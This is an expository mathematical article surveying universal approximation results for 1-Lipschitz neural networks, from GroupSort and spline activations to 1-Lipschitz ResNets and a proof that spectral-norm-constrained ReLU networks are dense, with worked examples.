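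The classical Stone–Weierstrass theorem concerns all continuous functions, and its best-known version requires a family that is closed under addition and multiplication. That version doesn't work for 1-Lipschitz functions, because the sum of two of them can have slope 2. Their maxima and minima are still 1-Lipschitz, so a constrained family can be closed under those operations. Anil and colleagues note that Yaacov published a similar lemma in 2010.

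The proof bounds the approximation to the target h first from above and then from below. Fix an error ε > 0 and a point x. For every other point y, some member f_y of the family agrees with h at both x and y, because h is 1-Lipschitz and so its values there are an admissible pair. Let V_y be the set of points where f_y < h + ε. The difference f_y − h is 2-Lipschitz and zero at y, so V_y contains every point less than ε/2 from y. The domain is compact, so finitely many of these sets cover it. Let F_x be the minimum of the corresponding functions f_y. Then F_x agrees with h at x, and it is below h + ε everywhere because each point lies in one of the chosen sets V_y, where F_x ≤ f_y < h + ε.

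Away from x, the function F_x may be far below h, so we repeat the step with the directions reversed. Let U_x be the set of points where F_x is greater than h − ε. It contains every point closer than ε/2 to x, so finitely many of the sets U_x cover the domain. The maximum of the corresponding functions F_x is above h − ε everywhere, and it is below h + ε because each F_x is. This maximum belongs to the family, which completes the proof.

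To illustrate the argument on the interval from 0 to 3, let the target h satisfy h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1, h(2) = 0 and h(3) = 1, with straight lines of slope 1 or −1 between these points. The family consists of all functions built from lines with slopes between −1 and 1 by taking maxima and minima. Let ε be 0.1.

- Start from x = 1. The line z passes through the target's values at 0 and 1, and stays below h + 0.1 until 1.05. The line 2 − z passes through the values at 1 and 2, and is below h + 0.1 from 0.95 onwards. Together the two ranges cover the interval, so F₁ = min(z, 2 − z). This is a tent that matches h as far as 2 and then keeps falling, to −1 at 3.
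- Now start from x = 3. The line z − 2 passes through the values at 2 and 3 and is below h + 0.1 everywhere, so it can serve as F₃ by itself.
- F₁ is above h − 0.1 until 2.05, and F₃ is above it from 1.95 onwards. The approximation is therefore max(min(z, 2 − z), z − 2), which in this case equals h exactly.

The min-max formula of Neumayer and colleagues for a finite set of samples has the same structure, with the maximum and minimum in the opposite order.

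The theorem holds for every norm on the inputs because the proof uses nothing about distance except the 1-Lipschitz condition. Anil and colleagues also write that a class is universal if and only if it is a lattice that separates points, but only the "if" direction is true. ReLU networks under the spectral-norm constraint are not a lattice, because they can represent x and −x but not their maximum, |x|. Goujon proved in 2026 that these networks are still universal.

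### Stacking two GroupSort networks

To apply the theorem, Anil and colleagues used MaxMin activations and two kinds of constraint. The first weight matrix must not turn an input of p-norm 1 into an output with a maximum norm above 1. If p is 2, this means that every row has Euclidean length at most 1. All later matrices must satisfy the ∞-norm constraint. The theorem states that these networks are dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions for the p-norm, for any p and on any closed and bounded domain, when the output is a single number. (The paper writes the constraints with norms equal to 1. Neumayer and colleagues restate them with norms of at most 1, and on an interval a one-layer network needs that freedom to have a slope below 1.)

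Such a network is 1-Lipschitz because every unit, including the output, is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input. Each row of the first matrix computes a 1-Lipschitz function. MaxMin replaces two such functions by their maximum and minimum, which are also 1-Lipschitz. Each row of a later matrix computes a weighted sum of units, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the result is 1-Lipschitz too.

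A single row is enough to fit two points, because a linear function that changes only along the line between them can take any admissible pair of values. The remaining step is to build max(f, g) from two networks f and g. Suppose they have the same depth.

1. Place the first matrix of f on top of the first matrix of g. The constraint applies to each row separately, so the taller matrix satisfies it.
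2. For each later layer, place the two matrices as blocks on the diagonal of a larger matrix and fill the rest with zeros. The two halves don't interact, and the absolute row sums stay the same.
3. The combined network now ends with the pair (f(x), g(x)). Apply MaxMin once more, then multiply by the row (1, 0) to get the maximum or by (0, 1) to get the minimum.

If one network is shallower than the other, we can add layers to it that multiply a sorted pair by the identity matrix and sort it again, which leaves the pair unchanged. The class of networks is therefore a lattice that separates points, so it is dense in the set of 1-Lipschitz functions.

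The zigzag target from the interval example needs only three matrices. The first is the column (1, −1, 1, 1), and adding the constants 0, 2, −2 and −2 gives z, 2 − z, z − 2 and z − 2. MaxMin replaces the first two with their maximum and minimum and leaves the equal pair unchanged. The second matrix keeps the minimum and one copy of z − 2, MaxMin sorts these two, and the row (1, 0) selects the larger. Every row of each matrix has one entry equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.

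The same kind of network computes the maximum of d numbers exactly, by comparing them in pairs as in a knockout tournament. Zhang and colleagues showed that every elementwise activation fails on this function under the ∞-norm constraint.

Sorting in groups of two loses no expressive power, because MaxMin layers can sort a list of any length by repeatedly comparing neighbours. The matrices between the comparisons only reorder coordinates, so they satisfy every p-norm constraint. Conversely, an activation that sorts its whole input can reproduce MaxMin. For example, if six coordinates all lie between −1 and 1, adding 20 to the first pair, 10 to the second and 0 to the third keeps the pairs separate when the activation sorts in descending order. The next layer can then subtract the constants. Anil and colleagues note that maxout, which keeps only the largest coordinate of each group, would also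 work in the proof.

### Why stacking breaks the spectral-norm constraint

Stacking fails under the spectral-norm constraint even for f(x) = x and g(x) = −x. Their weight matrices are the single numbers 1 and −1, each with spectral norm 1, but stacking them gives the column (1, −1), which has spectral norm √2. When x moves by 1, the pair (x, −x) moves by √2 in the Euclidean norm but only by 1 in the maximum norm. The first matrix of the zigzag network above has four entries of size 1, so its spectral norm is 2.

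Dividing the column by √2 restores the constraint, but MaxMin then returns the maximum divided by √2, and no later layer can scale it back up. The MaxMin network for |x| recovers the lost factor by also using the minimum, which is the negative of the maximum when the inputs are x and −x. For most pairs f and g, the minimum has no such relation to the maximum.

No arrangement of the network's connections makes the method work under the spectral-norm constraint. If f and g both rise with slope 1 in the same direction, the pair (f, g) moves √2 times as far as the input, so no layer of a network under this constraint can contain both at full size. Since max(f, g) is still 1-Lipschitz, the network would have to produce it without computing both f and g at full size in the same layer.

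Anil and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a footnote. Their experiments had found no 1-Lipschitz function that GroupSort networks with the spectral-norm constraint failed to approximate, and they left universality for these networks as an open question. They were less careful in the paper's conclusion, where they attributed universality to GroupSort combined with orthonormal weight matrices (matrices whose singular values are all 1), which the theorem doesn't cover.

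For p = 2, the theorem gives networks that are 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm and whose constraints are easy to check. But only the constraint on the first matrix uses the Euclidean norm. Neumayer and colleagues warn that the statement "can be misleading" because all the other matrices satisfy an ∞-norm constraint, which people rarely use in practice. Most people who want Euclidean certificates constrain the spectral norm of every matrix.

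### Several outputs in the maximum norm

A classifier needs one output for each class. In the maximum norm, a function with several outputs is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each output is. Anil and colleagues used this to extend their theorem to any number of outputs. If every matrix satisfies the ∞-norm constraint, GroupSort networks are dense in the functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm.

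The proof takes the maximum or minimum of two networks, f and g, output by output. It first stacks them into one network with outputs f₁, …, fₘ, g₁, …, gₘ. A permutation matrix then puts each fᵢ next to gᵢ, MaxMin sorts all the pairs at once, and a final matrix selects either all the maxima or all the minima.

This settled the question for GroupSort under the maximum norm. The remaining work was on the spectral norm and on whether simpler activations could replace GroupSort.

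### Three linear pieces match any elementwise activation

Neumayer and colleagues kept the p-norm constraint on every matrix and asked how much a better elementwise activation could help. They studied deep spline networks, in which each unit has its own piecewise linear activation whose shape is trained along with the weights. In practice, each activation typically has 10 to 50 breakpoints.

On a dataset of N training points, a 1-Lipschitz activation needs at most N − 1 linear pieces. It receives at most N different inputs, and joining its values at those inputs with straight segments gives a 1-Lipschitz spline that leaves the network's output at every training point unchanged. By the main theorem, three pieces are enough for any dataset. Under any p-norm constraint, networks whose activations have three linear pieces can approximate every function that networks with other 1-Lipschitz elementwise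 activations can.

The core of the proof is a statement about functions of one variable: every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function is a composition of 1-Lipschitz functions with at most three pieces each. Take the function s with five pieces that is

- x up to 1,
- 2 − x between 1 and 2,
- x − 2 between 2 and 4,
- 6 − x between 4 and 5,
- x − 4 beyond 5.

At x = 4, s reaches the value 2, which is higher than anything to the left, so we can split it there. Let u equal s up to 4 and continue with slope 1 afterwards. Then u has only three pieces: x, 2 − x and x − 2. Let v(t) also have three pieces: t up to 2, 4 − t from 2 to 3, and t − 2 beyond 3. Then v(u(x)) = s(x). For x up to 4, u is at most 2, so v leaves it unchanged. For larger x, u subtracts 2 from x, and v adds the remaining bends.

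The proof repeats such cuts until every factor has at most three pieces. When a function has no suitable breakpoint, the proof first mirrors part of the graph to create one, then uses a three-piece function to mirror that part back. If the outermost pieces have slopes below 1 in absolute value, another three-piece function first compresses the input there.

Inside a network, the factors become successive activation layers with identity matrices between them. The identity has norm 1 in every p-norm, so the extra layers satisfy the constraint. If an activation isn't piecewise linear, a 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function can approximate it on the bounded range of its inputs. Since every layer is 1-Lipschitz, later layers cannot amplify the errors of earlier ones, so the total error is at most the sum of the layers' errors.

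The theorem compares elementwise activations only with one another. As the last section explained, networks that use the best of these activations can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function under the spectral-norm constraint but not under the ∞-norm constraint.

Neumayer and colleagues also compared splines with GroupSort. Let M be the matrix with rows (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2). Multiply a pair (x₁, x₂) by M, take the absolute value of the second coordinate only, and multiply by M again. The result is

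(x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2 and (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)/2,

which are the maximum and the minimum. For example, (1, 3) becomes (4/√2, −2/√2), then (4/√2, 2/√2), and finally (3, 1). Both activations in the middle, the identity and the absolute value, are splines with at most two pieces.

M preserves Euclidean length, so under the spectral-norm constraint, spline networks can compute everything that GroupSort networks can. But M violates the ∞-norm constraint, and under that constraint GroupSort networks are more expressive than spline networks, because GroupSort is universal and no elementwise activation is.

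In 2023 Neumayer and colleagues knew of no result on whether GroupSort networks under the spectral-norm constraint could in turn imitate spline networks. Prach and Lampert's zigzag shows that they can't always do so exactly on the whole line. On a bounded domain, both kinds of network have been known to be universal since 2026, so each can approximate the other.

### Residual layers that fold their input

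ReLU can compute maxima and minima without losing slope if the layer around it has a different form. This is the starting point of Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*. A ResNet, or residual network, consists of layers that add a correction to their input and so compute x + F(x). If F has Lipschitz constant L, the general bound for such a layer is 1 + L, which is above 1 unless F is constant. A special form of correction avoids this:

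Φ(x) = x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b).

Here σ is ReLU, Wᵀ is the transpose of W, and τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The formula is one step of gradient descent on a convex function, with step size τ. Earlier papers, one of them co-written by Murari and Schönlieb, had used such layers to make classifiers more robust and to solve inverse problems, which means recovering a signal from indirect measurements.

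To see that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, take two inputs that differ by a vector d. When the input of a ReLU unit changes, its output changes in the same direction by between 0 and 1 times as much. So the two values of σ(Wx + b) differ by DWd, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and the outputs of the layer differ by

(I − τWᵀDW)d.

The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖W‖². With τ at most 2/‖W‖², the eigenvalues of I − τWᵀDW lie between −1 and 1. Because this matrix is also symmetric, it cannot lengthen any vector.

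The most useful case has the largest step, τ = 2. Let W be a single row w of length 1, with b = 0. If the dot product w·x is negative, ReLU returns zero and the layer leaves x unchanged. If w·x is positive, the layer returns x − 2(w·x)w, the mirror image of x in the plane perpendicular to w. The layer therefore folds space along that plane. Neumayer and colleagues describe the same fold as the Householder activation, which other researchers had proposed as a generalisation of MaxMin.

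In one dimension, with w = 1, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. No plain ReLU network of any depth can represent this function under the spectral-norm constraint. The layer can because the term x bypasses the activation, giving the layer slope 1 where ReLU is flat and slope −1 where ReLU is active.

With two coordinates and w = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer returns

(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)),

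which is the pair (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)). So one residual ReLU layer is the same thing as MaxMin. A second layer can compare this maximum with x₃, a third can compare the result with x₄, and after d − 1 layers the first coordinate holds the maximum of all d numbers. Sorting three numbers takes more than one layer. The matrix of derivatives I − τWᵀDW is always symmetric, while sorting three numbers sometimes moves them round in a cycle, which no symmetric matrix does.

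### Density for residual networks, with a free input matrix

The first density theorem of Murari and colleagues covers networks in which an affine map Q sends the input into a space of any dimension, residual layers follow, and a row vector of length 1 produces the output. The residual layers have matrices with spectral norm at most 1 and step sizes between 0 and 2. The networks of this form that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole are dense in the single-output functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm.

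The result has two proofs. One applies the Restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem and stacks two networks much as for GroupSort. The networks may differ in depth and step size. Residual layers with step size 0 leave their input unchanged, so adding them to the shallower network equalizes the depths. The step sizes can be matched by rescaling the weights and biases. Because ReLU(γt) = γReLU(t) for any positive γ, multiplying W and b by √γ has the same effect as multiplying the step size by γ. Once the two networks match, one more residual layer computes the maximum or minimum of their outputs.

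The other proof is more direct and also shows that the networks can exactly represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, including |x| and the hat function. Such a function is a maximum of minima of its linear pieces, and none of these pieces has a slope above 1 because the function is 1-Lipschitz. Q computes all the pieces at once, the residual layers take the minima and then the maxima, and the last row outputs the result. Since piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz functions are dense in the set of 1-Lipschitz functions, the networks are too.

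The theorem's weakness is that it places no limit on Q. If the target has 100 pieces that all rise with slope 1 in the same direction, only their added constants differ, so Q has 100 identical rows of length 1 and its spectral norm is 10. The obstacle to stacking remains, but only in the input matrix. The product of the norms then gives a bound of 10 for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The only remedy is to require the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to check.

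The residual networks that people train do limit the norm of Q to 1. Murari and colleagues state that their theory doesn't show that these networks are dense. They suggest leaving Q free and penalizing gradients longer than 1 at sampled points during training. This encourages a small Lipschitz constant but doesn't guarantee one, so the network no longer comes with a certificate.

On a bounded domain, Goujon's theorem implies that residual networks with an input matrix of norm 1 are also dense, provided that their layers can be as wide as necessary, because they can imitate plain constrained ReLU networks. With W = −I, b = 0 and τ = 1, the residual layer computes x + ReLU(−x), which is ReLU(x). With a large enough b, ReLU is active on the whole domain, and a layer with a single unit row and τ = 2 becomes a reflection with a shift. Combinations of these produce every rotation and every translation.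 Murari and colleagues show that residual layers can also shrink individual coordinates by any factor between 0 and 1. Every square matrix with spectral norm at most 1 is a rotation or reflection, followed by such a shrinking and then another rotation or reflection. Other matrices can be made square by adding zeros.

### Constraints on every part, but not on every layer

In their other main theorem, Murari and colleagues explicitly limit every part of the network. The hidden state consists of three single numbers and a vector that can hold a copy of the d-dimensional input x, so d + 3 coordinates are enough. Each residual layer replaces the first two numbers with their maximum and minimum, leaves the third unchanged, and may apply another residual layer to the vector. Affine maps between these layers move information among the three numbers and the vector.

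The constraint on these affine maps is a block version of the ∞-norm constraint. For each output block, the spectral norms of the submatrices that feed into it from the four input blocks must add up to at most 1. For the final row, the absolute values of the weights must add up to at most 1. By the same argument as for GroupSort, with blocks in place of units, each block is a 1-Lipschitz function of the original input at every stage, and so is the output.

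To compute the maximum of three linear functions ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, the network goes through these steps:

1. The input map produces (ℓ₁(x), ℓ₂(x), 0, x).
2. A residual layer turns the first two numbers into their maximum and minimum.
3. An affine map keeps the maximum and overwrites the minimum with ℓ₃(x), which it computes from the stored copy of x.
4. Another residual layer compares the two numbers, and the first now holds the maximum of all three.

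To compute a maximum of several minima, the network computes one minimum at a time and keeps the largest so far as the third number. It can therefore represent any piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, so the class is dense.

These networks are 1-Lipschitz by construction, and the constraints are practical to enforce during training. But the affine maps are not 1-Lipschitz by themselves in the Euclidean norm. In step 3 the map outputs both ℓ₃(x) and x, and if ℓ₃ has slope 1, this stretches some distances by √2. The theorem therefore doesn't answer the question about the layer-wise constraint. It is closer to the GroupSort theorem for Euclidean inputs, which also tracks individual 1-Lipschitz functions through the network. It also resembles that theorem because the residual layers in its proof only compute a maximum and a minimum and leave the copy of x unchanged. Murari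 and colleagues kept the extra freedom in the definition because they expect it to make trained networks more efficient.

Murari and colleagues describe their theorems as the first universality guarantees for 1-Lipschitz ResNets. Both are about functions with a single output.

### Several outputs in the Euclidean norm

Murari and colleagues also give a lemma for functions with c outputs, but they note that the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. The proof approximates each output to within ε/√c by a separate 1-Lipschitz network and stacks the results, so the total error in the Euclidean norm is at most ε. The stacked network, however, can have a Lipschitz constant as large as √c, which is about 3.2 for ten outputs. A small error doesn't rule this out, because each output can stay within 0.001 of its target and still have many tiny zigzags with slope 1. Murari and colleagues leave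 enforcing the constraint to future research.

The lattice property itself fails for functions with several outputs in the Euclidean norm, so a better way of stacking would not be enough. For t between 0 and 1, let f(t) = (t, 0) and g(t) = (0, t). Both are 1-Lipschitz. Their maximum, taken output by output, is (t, t), which moves √2 times as far as t and so is not 1-Lipschitz. Therefore, no class of 1-Lipschitz networks that contains f and g can be closed under maxima. In the maximum norm, (t, t) moves only as far as t, which is why the theorem of Anil and colleagues extends to several outputs in that norm.

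Neumayer and colleagues expected the extension to several outputs to be "highly nontrivial", and Goujon notes that a 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues still described this case as unknown. Goujon's proof covers several outputs without using a lattice of networks.

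## The proof that plain ReLU networks suffice in the Euclidean norm

In the Euclidean norm, no useful class of constrained networks with several outputs is closed under maxima, so a proof cannot combine functions by taking their maximum. Goujon's proof instead moves finitely many inputs through space in small steps until each is close to its target output. Constrained ReLU layers can carry out every step.

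The theorem applies to any map f from a closed and bounded set K in ℝᵈ to ℝᵐ that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, for any d and m. For every ε > 0, there is a ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose output is within ε of f(x) for every x in K. These networks cannot approximate any other map on K arbitrarily well. Goujon sets no limit on width or depth, and the proof uses the freedom in both.

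Goujon also wrote the proof in Lean 4, which checked every step down to the standard axioms of its mathematical library. To rely on the result, a reader therefore only has to read the definition of the networks and the statement of the theorem. A large language model helped with the construction, the formalization and the first draft of the paper.

### From a function to finitely many points

As in the density proof for networks constrained only as a whole, it is enough to approximate f at finitely many points. Choose x₁, …, x_N in K such that every point of K is less than ε/3 from one of them, and let yᵢ = f(xᵢ). If a constrained network sends each xᵢ to within ε/3 of yᵢ, its error is below ε everywhere on K, because the network and f are both 1-Lipschitz.

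We still have to show that a constrained network can send each point xᵢ as close as we like to its target yᵢ, given that no two of the yᵢ are further apart than the corresponding xᵢ. For a single output, the min-max formula of Neumayer and colleagues gives a 1-Lipschitz function through the samples, but the formula has no counterpart for vector outputs. In Goujon's proof, the number of outputs affects only how many coordinates the yᵢ have.

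The network can approximate the function in stages. Each stage is 1-Lipschitz, so it doesn't enlarge earlier errors, and the total error is at most the sum of the stages' errors.

### A quarter turn through extra dimensions

Moving each point in a straight line from xᵢ to yᵢ doesn't work in general. If f(x) = −x, all the points meet at zero halfway, and no 1-Lipschitz map can separate them again.

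Goujon avoids this by adding dimensions. The network first sends xᵢ to (xᵢ, 0), a vector with d + m coordinates. The point then follows the path

(cos φ · xᵢ, sin φ · yᵢ)

as the angle φ grows from 0 to 90 degrees. It ends at (0, yᵢ), and the network drops the first d coordinates. The squared distance between two points on the path is

cos²φ · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + sin²φ · ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖².

The two weights add up to 1. As φ grows, weight shifts from the distance between the inputs to the distance between the outputs, which is no larger, so the points never move apart. For f(x) = −x, the distances between the points stay the same because the whole arrangement rotates through a right angle.

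Geometers have also used this path to study the Kneser–Poulsen conjecture, which is about unions of disks whose centres move apart. *Pushing disks apart* calls the path "fairly well-known" and credits the formula to Alexander. *The Kneser–Poulsen conjecture for d+5 balls and uniform contractions* (2026) replaces the cosine and sine with √(1 − t) and √t, so that every squared distance changes at a constant rate.

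The path shows that a 1-Lipschitz map could take the points from each position to the next, but not that a constrained ReLU network could. To prove the latter, Goujon cuts the path into J equal turns and makes each turn a proximal map.

### Proximal maps and the cost of a turn

Let φ now denote a convex function. Its proximal map sends a point v to the point u that minimizes

φ(u) + ½‖u − v‖².

The first term pulls u towards points where φ is low, and the second keeps u near v. For φ(u) = |u|, the proximal map is soft thresholding by 1, which constrained ReLU networks can't represent exactly. The proof can therefore only show that these networks approximate proximal maps.

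At the minimum, the displacement v − u equals the slope of φ at u. (Where φ has a corner, it equals one of the slopes that fit under the corner.) The slopes of a convex function never decrease along a line, and this limits how a proximal map can move two points relative to each other. Let Δ be the difference between the two points before the move and Δ′ the difference after it. Then

‖Δ′‖² ≤ ⟨Δ′, Δ⟩.

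Maps with this property are called firmly non-expansive. If θ is the angle between Δ and Δ′, the right-hand side is ‖Δ′‖ · ‖Δ‖ · cos θ, and so

‖Δ′‖ ≤ cos θ · ‖Δ‖.

A proximal map that turns a difference by θ must therefore shrink it to at most cos θ times its original length. A rotation preserves length, but it turns all differences in the same way. The network has to turn the difference between each pair of samples towards its own target direction, and a single rotation generally can't do this for every pair.

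The cost matters for pairs of samples that are as far apart at the end as at the start, because the path turns their difference through the full 90 degrees. A single proximal map would shrink it by cos 90°, which is zero. With two turns of 45 degrees, each keeps a factor of 0.71, and half the length survives. With J turns, each of angle π/(2J), the surviving factor is

cos(π/2J)ᴶ.

This factor approaches 1 as J grows. When the angle θ is small, each turn loses a fraction of about θ²/2. Doubling the number of turns halves the angle and quarters the loss per turn, so the total loss falls by half. Goujon proves that the factor is at least 1 − π²/(8J). With 100 turns, the loss is at most 1.3%.

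To let every turn satisfy the inequality, Goujon shrinks the whole path. After k turns, sample i is at (aₖxᵢ, bₖyᵢ), where

aₖ = cᵏ cos kθ, bₖ = cᵏ sin kθ, θ = π/(2J), c = cos θ.

The sample finally arrives at cᴶyᵢ instead of yᵢ, and a large enough J makes the difference negligible.

It remains to find the convex function behind each turn. Write uᵢ for the position of sample i after the turn and gᵢ for its position before the turn minus uᵢ. The function must have slope gᵢ at uᵢ. Goujon uses the maximum of one affine function per sample,

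φ(z) = maxᵢ (ηᵢ + ⟨gᵢ, z − uᵢ⟩),

which is convex and has slope gᵢ wherever piece i is the highest. So the heights ηᵢ must make piece i the highest one at uᵢ. Suppose the turn changes the first factor from a to a′, and let A = (a − a′)a′. With

ηᵢ = ½A(‖xᵢ‖² − ‖yᵢ‖²),

piece i exceeds piece j at the point uᵢ by exactly

½A(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).

The factor A is nonnegative because a is nonnegative and never increases, and the bracket is nonnegative because the yᵢ are no further apart than the xᵢ. Each piece is therefore the highest where it needs to be, so the proximal map of φ applies the turn to all samples at once.

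### From proximal maps to ReLU layers

The rest of the proof uses projections to build these proximal maps out of ReLU layers. The projection onto a set sends each point to the nearest point of the set. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as a line in the plane. A single ReLU layer can project onto a half-space, so Goujon first turns the proximal map into a projection onto a more complicated set, and then breaks that projection down into projections onto half-spaces.

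For a small number δ > 0, take the graph of δφ and all points above it. Start from the point that lies over v at the very low height −1/δ, and project it onto this set. After adding a constant, we can assume that φ isn't negative at the points that matter. The squared distance from the starting point to the point of the graph over z is

‖z − v‖² + (1/δ + δφ(z))² = ‖z − v‖² + 2φ(z) + 1/δ² + δ²φ(z)².

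The term 1/δ² doesn't depend on z, and the last term is tiny when δ is small. The remaining terms add up to twice the quantity that the proximal map minimizes, so the projection lies almost exactly over the proximal map's output. For example, the proximal map of |u| sends 2 to 1. With δ = 0.1, we project the point (2, −10) onto the region above the graph of 0.1|z|, and the result lies over 0.990. With δ = 0.01, it lies over 0.9999.

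Since φ is a maximum of affine functions, the region above its graph is the intersection of half-spaces, one for each sample. Goujon adds one more to keep the height from being negative. Repeatedly projecting onto each half-space in turn leads to a point in the intersection, but not necessarily the one nearest the starting point. For example, suppose the half-planes are t ≤ 0 and s + t ≤ 0 in the (s, t) plane, and the starting point is (1, 1). The first projection gives (1, 0) and the second gives (½, −½). This point lies in both half-planes, so further projections don't move it, but the point of the intersection nearest to (1, 1) is (0, 0).

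A method Halpern introduced in 1967 corrects this. After every round of projections, we take a weighted average of the result and the starting point, with a small weight α on the starting point. For a fixed α, the process converges to a single point. Browder proved in the same year that, as α goes to zero, this limit approaches the point of the intersection nearest the starting point. In the example, the process converges to about (0.18, 0.018) for α = 0.1 and to about (0.020, 0.0002) for α = 0.01.

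Averaging two networks doesn't violate the spectral-norm constraint, although stacking them at full size does. The first matrix makes two copies of the input, scaled by √α and √(1 − α). The squares of these factors add up to 1, so the pair has the same norm as the input. Each network is then applied to its own copy at the reduced scale, which for a ReLU network only requires rescaling the biases. A final matrix multiplies the two outputs by √α and √(1 − α) again and adds them, which gives the networks weights of α and 1 − α. A maximum would need both networks at full size, so the stacking argument for MaxMin fails under the spectral norm.

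Finally, consider one half-space, consisting of all z with ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ β, where u has length 1. The projection works in three steps:

1. An orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves all lengths, rotates the space so that u points along the last coordinate axis.
2. The activation replaces the last coordinate t by min(t, β) and leaves the others alone.
3. The transpose of Q rotates the space back.

ReLU can do the second step on a bounded domain, because

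min(t, β) = β − ReLU(β − t) for every t, and t = ReLU(t + B) − B for t ≥ −B.

The first formula truncates the last coordinate, and the second leaves the other coordinates unchanged if B is large enough for the domain. Apart from the ReLU, both formulas only change signs and add constants, which the neighbouring affine maps can absorb without increasing their spectral norms. So each half-space projection takes one ReLU layer, and the matrices between two such layers combine into a single matrix whose norm is still at most 1.

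### The absolute value, step by step

Goujon's recipe becomes simple for |x| on the interval from −1 to 1. The calculation below applies the recipe to this case and doesn't appear in the paper. It gives a sufficient depth for each slope, not necessarily the smallest.

Each x starts at the point (x, 0) in the plane, so the inputs form a horizontal line. After k turns, x should be at (aₖx, bₖ|x|). These points form a V whose arms have length cᵏ and rise at the angle kθ. Each turn therefore raises the arms by θ and multiplies their length by cos θ.

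Two half-plane projections are enough for a fold, with no lifting or anchoring. The first uses the line through the origin that rises to the right at the new angle, (k + 1)θ, and projects every point below the line onto it. The right arm lies at an angle θ below this line, so the projection turns the arm by θ and multiplies its length by cos θ. The left arm lies above the line and stays where it is. The second projection, the mirror image of the first, then folds the left arm.

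With J = 4, each fold turns the arms by 22.5 degrees. The input x = 1 starts at (1, 0) and moves to

- (0.854, 0.354) after the first fold,
- (0.604, 0.604) after the second,
- (0.302, 0.729) after the third.

The input −1 follows the mirrored path. A fourth fold would bring the two arms together on the vertical axis, but it would move the points only sideways, so the network can skip it and output the height, which is cos(22.5°)⁴|x| ≈ 0.729|x|.

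In the first projection, the ReLU layer represents a point (s, t) by its position along the new line, p = 0.924s + 0.383t, and by how far it lies below the line, q = 0.383s − 0.924t. Its two units compute ReLU(p + 1) and ReLU(−q). For x = 1, q is 0.383, so the second unit returns zero and the point lands on the line. For x = −1, q is −0.383, and both units pass their inputs through unchanged. The next matrix recovers p and the clipped q from the two units, changes signs where necessary, and rotates the plane for the next projection.

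The finished network has two units in each layer and 2(J − 1) ReLU layers:

| Turns J | Angle of each fold | Length lost per fold | ReLU layers | Slope reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 29% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 22.5° | 7.6% | 6 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 11.3° | 1.9% | 14 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 5.6° | 0.48% | 30 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 2.8° | 0.12% | 62 | 0.96 |
| 123 | 0.73° | 0.008% | 244 | 0.99 |

The first row shows that these depths are not minimal. For J = 2, the boundaries of the two half-planes are perpendicular, so one hidden ReLU layer can cut off both coordinates at once and produce |x|/2. One hidden layer cannot get the error below ¼, but the six layers for J = 4 can, because 0.73|x| + 0.14 is within 0.14 of |x| everywhere on this interval.

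All the matrices in this network have singular values equal to 1, so the loss of slope comes entirely from ReLU. When a point is on the folding arm, ReLU sets one of its two coordinates to zero. Along the arm, that coordinate changes by only sin θ per unit of length, so by Pythagoras the other changes by √(1 − sin²θ) = cos θ. A ReLU layer can therefore bend its input while losing very little slope, if the axis of the coordinate it sets to zero is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the input varies.

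This result is consistent with the theorems on exact representation. Anil and colleagues proved that a constrained ReLU network with slope 1 or −1 almost everywhere is linear, and the networks in the table never reach slope 1 or −1 on either arm. Each has a nonzero error, and only the limit of the sequence equals |x|. ReLU networks do lose some slope when they are nonlinear, but depth can make the loss arbitrarily small. The approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

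### Answers for MaxMin, splines and several outputs

Several questions that earlier papers left open now have short answers. The answers for MaxMin and splines follow easily from Goujon's theorem, though the paper does not state them.

The universality of ReLU networks implies that GroupSort networks with spectral-norm constraints are also universal, a question Anil and colleagues left open in 2019. MaxMin turns the pair (t, 0) into (ReLU(t), −ReLU(−t)). A MaxMin network can therefore imitate a ReLU layer if we add a row of zeros, with zero bias, after each row of the weight matrix. Columns of zeros in the next matrix discard the second member of each pair. Rows and columns of zeros don't change a spectral norm, so every constrained ReLU network can be written as a constrained MaxMin network with layers twice as wide. Anil and colleagues gave this identity in an appendix to their 2019 paper,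 where they showed how GroupSort can reproduce other activations, but they lacked a universality theorem for ReLU. They also showed that the absolute value, used as an activation, has the same expressive power as MaxMin under the spectral-norm constraint, so networks built from it are universal too.

Universality also holds under their stricter design rule, which requires all the singular values of every matrix to equal 1. Any square matrix with spectral norm at most 1 is a block of an orthogonal matrix twice its size, and adding zeros makes other matrices square. A network can therefore add zeros to its vector, apply the orthogonal matrix, and drop the coordinates it doesn't need. Each of these operations uses a matrix whose singular values are all 1. On a bounded domain, adding large constants lets the activations between these operations leave their inputs unchanged. The unproved statement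 in the 2019 paper's conclusion is therefore true on bounded domains, and it also holds for ReLU.

In 2022, Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues asked whether constrained networks are universal when their activations are splines with three linear pieces, a question they expected to be "very challenging". Under the spectral-norm constraint these networks are universal, because splines with up to three pieces include ReLU. ReLU networks can therefore approximate as well as networks with any other elementwise activation under this constraint. The 2022 paper described ReLU as too limiting for constrained networks, which is still true for exact representation and for approximation under the ∞-norm constraint.

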